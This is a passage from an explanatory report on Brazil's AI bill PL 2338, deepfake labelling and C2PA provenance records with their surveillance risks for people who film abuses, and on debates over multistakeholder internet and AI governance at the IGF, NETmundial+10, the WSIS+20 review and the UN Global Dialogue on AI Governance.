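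By early December 2026 the Chamber had still not passed the bill and had little time left to do so that year. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess. Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, names the 2027 budget as a main priority and mentions several bills that the Chamber fast-tracked that day, but not the AI bill. When new deputies take their seats on 1 February 2027, the Chamber's rules will shelve many unfinished bills but not those that came from the Senate. PL 2338 will therefore remain active, but its special committee will be dissolved, and the new Chamber may have to choose another rapporteur.

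### Deepfakes and the limits of a label

Brazil already has some rules on deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI. In February 2024 the Superior Electoral Court banned them in campaign material and required labels on other AI-generated election content. Candidates who break the ban can lose their registration or their seat. Since April 2025 the penalty for psychological violence against women has been higher when the offender uses AI to alter the victim's image or voice.

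PL 2338 would go further by requiring AI systems that generate content to include an identifier from which others can check its origin. It leaves the details to later regulation. One candidate for the job is C2PA, a technical standard for provenance whose records go by the name of Content Credentials. The record is made in four steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator notes facts about the file, such as the time, the device, the edits and whether AI produced any of it. Some tools can add a location or the creator's name.
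2. The software calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture or sound.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. A digital certificate links that key to its holder, often the maker of the device or software.
4. It attaches the signed record to the file. A later editing program can add its own record and refer back to the first.

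To check a file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. If all three checks pass, the file has not changed since the key holder signed it.

That is useful, but it doesn't show that the picture is true. A camera will sign a staged scene or a photograph of a screen showing a fake, and a genuine video can carry a false caption. The signing device can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign an image it had not taken. A missing record doesn't prove anything either, because many devices do not create one and a screenshot or an upload to a social network can remove it.

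Provenance is most valuable for countering false claims that a real video is a deepfake. As people learn how easy it is to fabricate a video, anyone caught on a real one can more plausibly call it fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". WITNESS describes such denials of real atrocity footage as a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. A valid provenance record makes the denial harder. But if the public comes to expect these records, officials could dismiss footage that lacks one, and the people who most need to avoid being traced would be the easiest to discredit.

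### Geneva and the people who film

Martins dos Santos has worked on these questions mainly by organising and moderating discussions. WITNESS held a workshop on the subject in Brazil in 2024, and the programme of the 2025 Internet Governance Forum listed her as online moderator of a session on provenance, but neither is a record of her own opinions.

On 8 July 2026, alongside the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, WITNESS and the Forum on Information and Democracy brought together officials, aid workers, journalists, standards bodies and technology companies at the Red Cross federation's headquarters in Geneva. Martins dos Santos moderated the first panel. According to WITNESS, she asked who suffers when trust in information collapses and urged participants to "draw a line through" their parallel efforts rather than each "creating little wheels" in isolation.

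Her colleague Jacobo Castellanos gave one answer at the same session, where he launched *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report he wrote as lead author. It warns that making content trustworthy could endanger journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers. If someone films police violence on a phone that signs its videos, the time, place and device in the record help a court to believe the video, but they also help the police to find whoever filmed it. Leaving out the name may not be enough, because a certificate that signs several videos can link them to the same phone, and a single identifiable video could then expose the person behind all of them.

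About thirty experts reviewed the report, which describes seven scenarios of abuse and groups the routes to harm into three types: regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures. A law that made filmmakers attach their names would be regulatory misuse, and an app that recorded a location without telling the user would be an implementation failure. Such scenarios show that a harm is possible, but not how often it happens. C2PA's defenders can fairly reply that the standard does not require a creator's name and allows people to withhold some details. That choice protects people only while governments, platforms and device makers respect it, so Castellanos called for limits on the system's use before harm occurs.

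This is a reason for Brazil to treat labels on AI-generated content differently from records attached to real footage. A label on AI-generated content needs to show that AI was involved and which tool was used, but not who used it, so the duty in PL 2338 could work without exposing anyone. A record attached to real footage carries much greater risk and should stay voluntary, and neither courts nor platforms should treat its absence as a sign of forgery.

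The bill's wording is broad enough that the regulator filling in the details could require more information than a label needs. In a December letter that WITNESS signed, CDR asked for rules that make synthetic content identifiable and hold "the agents involved" accountable. In the bill, "agents" means those who develop, distribute or operate AI systems. If the term were applied to everyone who posts a video, holding them accountable would require the kind of identification that WITNESS warned against seven months after the letter.

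Rules on police access matter as much as the label itself. One of the bills the Chamber fast-tracked on 2 December 2026 would set rules for platforms to give users' data to the police without a judge's approval. If that data included provenance records, the police could use them to find someone who had filmed an officer, even if the AI law did not require the person's name.

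## Who takes part in global internet and AI governance

Martins dos Santos has also spent much of her career in international meetings, arguing about who should help to write the rules for the internet and AI. The dispute predates her career and came to a head at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held by the United Nations in two stages, in 2003 and 2005. The United States wanted the private sector to lead on the internet. China replied that private leadership had worked for a million users, but that governments had to step in as the number approached a billion. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a specialist in internet governance, recalls in Digital Watch's *Workshop 11* (2025) that a working group broke the deadlock by proposing that all sides share the task. The summit accepted this and created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), but did not settle how the arrangement would work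 in practice.

### Her case for multistakeholder governance

At an IGF workshop on 18 December 2024, Martins dos Santos said that governments talk to companies because money is involved and to technical experts for other reasons, but that there is "nothing that makes them talk to civil society" (captions in Internet Governance Forum, *WS209 Multistakeholder Best Practices*, 2024). Activists who know a country's consultation procedures well may get a hearing, she added, depending on the country. She argued that multistakeholder processes fill this gap by including people who speak for users and have no financial interest in the result.

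Her examples were the Marco Civil and the LGPD, which she said people from different sectors had co-written at the invitation of rapporteurs in Congress. The public record can't confirm that the LGPD was co-written. The examples also show a gap in her argument, because nothing obliged Brazil's government or Congress to open up the drafting of either law. Civil society took part because people in power chose to let it.

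In May 2025, Luis Fernando Castro, a former board member of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), warned that a bill in Congress would put the committee under Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. CGI.br was about to turn 30, and it is the body that advocates of multistakeholder governance abroad most often cite as proof that the model works.

Part of the serious case for leaving decisions to governments comes from poorer countries. The workshop's moderator, Anriette Esterhuysen of APC, who does much of her work in Africa, said that many governments work readily with companies and civil society at home but become cautious in global meetings. They already feel weak beside richer states there, and an open process means dealing with companies and campaigners too.

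Manal Ismail, of Egypt's telecommunications regulator, added that an official who speaks for a country can't improvise. But she said this caution had eased at ICANN. When she first went to a meeting of its committee of governments, the door was locked. The committee now holds all its meetings in the open, and she said that sharing topics in advance and providing live interpretation had also helped. Her account supports Martins dos Santos, because it suggests that some official reluctance has practical causes that organisers can remove.

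### Objections in the workshop

The sharpest challenge came from an audience member, Lina, whom Digital Watch's *WS #209 Multistakeholder Best Practices* (2024) identifies as a representative of the peace-building organisation Search for Common Ground. She said that only lawsuits, the threat of fines and extreme damage to their reputations seemed to make technology companies act. The companies had long known about harm to women and children on their services, she said, but changed only when European regulation forced them to, and the Global South did not benefit.

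Martins dos Santos replied that the IGF is a place to discuss ideas and has no power to regulate. She then turned to Brazil's laws and her argument about whom governments listen to. This partly answers the objection, because someone has to write the laws that carry the fines, and the fines will probably be small if the government listens only to companies. But her own experience supports much of the objection. The coalition behind the "Five Asks" spent a year making requests to the companies and then declared that the companies had ignored it.

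Flavia Alves of Meta, who was on the panel, said the company supported regulation when the process was open and allowed it to comment. Meta had that opportunity with PL 2630, and during the fight over the bill it reportedly gave a deputy material for the claim that the bill would censor the Bible. Companies can still lobby elsewhere when civil society takes part in the process.

The panel also disagreed about the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Martins dos Santos said that processes like the Compact posed "a rather serious risk" to the IGF's way of working, in which anyone can attend and speak. At another session of the same forum, she said that the negotiations had made existing bodies compete with one another, which she believed was unintentional, and that some feared losing their missions. She said the IGF was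 "put to the side". She still considered the Compact more relevant than the WSIS agreements to urgent subjects such as AI and disinformation.

Esterhuysen found the process frustrating but defended the negotiators. Many people had told her it was among the most inclusive the UN General Assembly had run, and the diplomats in charge had done a lot of extra work to gather outside views. Alves thought companies, technical experts and civil society should have had more say, and wanted the negotiators to show what they had done with the comments they received.

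Both judgements can be true, because the General Assembly consists of governments and a negotiation that is open by its standards can still be closed by the IGF's. Martins dos Santos did not answer Esterhuysen's defence directly. Luca Belli, a Brazilian law professor, objected instead that the Compact contained almost nothing on who would carry out its promises or with what money.

Esterhuysen also asked whether doing this well takes a lot of money and time. Martins dos Santos did not address the question in the workshop, but at the other session she had listed training and proper resources among the conditions for a fair process. The cost limits her case, because each new forum that is open to everyone favours those who can afford to follow them all. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official, similarly said that every added layer of complexity makes a process less inclusive.

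### NETmundial+10 and the São Paulo guidelines

She proposed judging openness by a document she had helped produce. NETmundial+10 met in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April 2024, ten years after the conference at which Rousseff signed the Marco Civil. CGI.br convened it and appointed a High-Level Executive Committee to run it. CGI.br's *Results on Public Online Consultation* (2024) lists Martins dos Santos among the committee's civil society members, along with Bia Barbosa, who had spoken for CDR at the data protection hearings.

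According to NETmundial+10's *Final Report* (2024), the committee designed an online consultation that drew 154 written contributions between 1 and 15 April. Contributors rated their agreement with statements about internet governance, ranked twelve draft guidelines by importance and proposed wording. The committee then prepared a draft for participants to revise at the meeting. The final version has thirteen guidelines. Under the first, organisers should be "mindful of power asymmetries", a phrase that wasn't in the drafts contributors had ranked. The published record doesn't show what Martins dos Santos herself contributed to the text.

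On the first day she co-moderated a session on global challenges with the committee's chair, Renata Mielli, and a representative of the International Chamber of Commerce. Digital Watch's *Global challenges for the governance of the digital world* (2024) summarises the debate. Denmark's technology ambassador, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, asked how many people had ever gone home from such a conference thinking it had made the internet safer. Florian Martin-Bariteau, of the University of Ottawa, said the draft seemed not to address where meetings are held, although queer and trans people, among others, cannot travel safely everywhere.

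The final statement calls for IGF host countries to be chosen more transparently, with human rights and accessibility taken into account. Lea Kaspar (2024), in *NETmundial +10*, attributes this passage to coordinated pressure from civil society groups.

Martins dos Santos made the demand again in December of that year, when the IGF met in Saudi Arabia. She wanted the choice of host to take into account participants' safety and whether part of the community would stay away. She said far fewer people than usual had come from civil society, her own group, and that she missed her colleagues from Latin America. Alves said few companies had come either, so safety may not fully explain the low attendance.

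The weak point of NETmundial+10 was that few governments took part. Kaspar, who runs the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital, cites figures showing that governments sent 10 of the 154 contributions (6.49%), while civil society sent 62 (40.26%). Only 15 countries had government representatives at the meeting. The guidelines are not binding, so they depend on the goodwill of governments, the group that took the least part in writing them.

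### Applying the guidelines to the WSIS review

Besides the thirteen guidelines, NETmundial+10 (2024) sets out twelve steps for running a process, partly as a way to assess processes that are multistakeholder only in name. Isabelle Lois, a Swiss official on the December panel, called the steps a "litmus test", and Martins dos Santos proposed using them to examine the Compact and the 2025 review of WSIS.

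The review is a good case to try because Suela Janina, Albania's ambassador to the UN, who led it with Kenya's ambassador, explained the planned procedure in advance. She did so in May 2025 at EuroDIG, a yearly European forum on internet governance. EuroDIG's *Why the WSIS+20 Review Matters* (2025) records her speech and lists Martins dos Santos on the session's organising team. The table compares the steps with that plan. It also draws on Kleinwächter's account of the consultations and, for the last two steps, on a talk by Gitanjali Sah of the International Telecommunication Union in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #20 WSis+20 High Level Event 2025 Ocp Special Briefing* (2025).

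| Step in the guidelines | The WSIS review, as of mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope the issue | Governments set the terms in a resolution of March 2025, and the two ambassadors then gathered suggestions |
| 2. Identify stakeholders | Civil society, technical experts, companies, academics and young people |
| 3. Engage them | At least two informal consultations, plus sessions at three conferences |
| 4. Share information | A timetable and a discussion paper promised ahead of the first draft |
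| 5. Ensure equitable participation | All three conferences in Europe: Paris, Norway and Geneva |
| 6. Facilitate dialogue | Outside groups consulted separately from the negotiations between governments |
| 7. Prepare draft outcomes | One consultation before the first draft and one during the negotiations |
| 8. Factor in feedback | A promise to consider all contributions, but no procedure for passing them to negotiators |
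| 9. Open decision-making | Governments negotiate and decide |
| 10. Community powers | No way for others to challenge the result |
| 11. Implementation and accountability | UN agencies each responsible for set areas, such as farming or cybersecurity |
| 12. Monitor and adapt | No agreed indicators to measure progress in those areas |

The plan informed and consulted people reasonably well but was much weaker on what happened to their advice. In the review's defence, only governments vote in the General Assembly, and nobody had offered outsiders a share in the decision. The eighth step is therefore the more telling failure, because governments could have published what they did with each proposal and still kept every vote.

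Outside advice can have an effect even without such a procedure. Wout de Natris, who coordinates an IGF group on internet standards, twice had two minutes to speak at UN consultations in New York. He said that official documents later mentioned such groups, but he could not explain how that happened, so his experience offers little guidance to others.

At the 2025 workshop recorded by Digital Watch, Kaspar criticised the steps themselves, saying that the first two should determine how organisers carry out the rest. The guidelines set the same steps for a global agreement and for a response to a cyberattack, which cannot wait for several rounds of public comment. Martins dos Santos read out the workshop's closing messages, including a warning that seeking consensus where power is unequal can silence minorities, so organisers should record disagreements. She was summarising the panel, but the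 warning fits her long-standing concern with whose views are heard.

### The future of the IGF

The review also had to decide whether the IGF would continue. NETmundial+10 had asked for at least ten more years, and the EuroDIG session called for a permanent mandate. In December 2025 the General Assembly made the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations. The review did poorly on several of the twelve steps, yet it gave supporters of the IGF more than NETmundial+10 had requested. The steps can show whether people had a fair say, but not whether the result will be good.

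Martins dos Santos had hoped the review would make the IGF stronger and more participatory, which requires more than making it permanent. She knew the forum's weaknesses from working within it. In 2024 she sat on its Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which organises the annual meeting. By June 2025 she had left that group but was co-facilitating the IGF's strategy working group.

At the December workshop she presented that group's recommendations, which included using the IGF to follow up on the rival Compact, building closer ties with the UN agencies that carry out the WSIS agreements, and improving the work done between annual meetings.

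Chris Buckridge, who served on the advisory group with her, said the IGF had not worked out how to get its discussions to decision-makers, a problem these plans would have to solve. Lois, who is also involved in the forum, observed that few people read the written summary from each meeting, and suggested taking the summaries to meetings where governments work on regulation. Both wanted the IGF to stay a place for discussion. Some officials have come to value its openness, including a government delegate who doubted the forum at first but changed their mind because no subject is off limits and participants propose the topics themselves.

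### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN General Assembly created a separate forum for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after the Compact called for further work on the subject. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society all attended, so the questions Martins dos Santos had raised about the Compact soon came up there too.

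WITNESS (2026) sent its advice to the organisers on 7 May. The submission has no named author, so its proposals are the organisation's, but several match what Martins dos Santos said in 2024. WITNESS asked for safe host countries that people can enter without visa trouble, funding for participants who need it, and regular reports on which contributions the organisers had and had not used. It also wanted civil society to be able to speak during sessions without registering beforehand, and protection for activists who might face reprisals for attending.

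Its most specific request, taken from a civil society project called MAP-AI, was that at least half the speaking time go to participants from outside government. This would be easy to check, but "outside government" includes companies. Unless the organisers also divided that half, the largest AI developers could take much of it and leave civil society no better off.

Five civil society coalitions published their assessment of the Dialogue on 31 July in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the chairs and called the meeting an important start. But they found that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented, that human rights were discussed unevenly, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly to each other. Judged by the São Paulo steps, the Dialogue fell short on equitable participation and on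 dialogue between participants.

The coalitions gave no figures for attendance or speaking time, so it's hard to say how large these gaps were or to check next time whether they have narrowed. Their practical requests are easier to follow up. They asked the UN to help people from the Global South get visas, to confirm speakers explicitly, and to settle any panel changes at least two weeks ahead. The visa request complicates the demand for safe host countries, because Geneva is safer than Saudi Arabia for many activists, but some may be unable to enter Switzerland.

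WITNESS's *At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says the organisation helped shape the report through two of the coalitions. The report does include one of WITNESS's proposals, a working group on authentic content and reliable information that would have members from every sector and start before the second Dialogue in New York. The coalitions also urged the chairs of that meeting to attend the IGF, which falls midway between the two Dialogues, and consult people there on the agenda. If they do, the IGF will have the kind of role in UN negotiations that Martins dos Santos said it had lost during the Compact.
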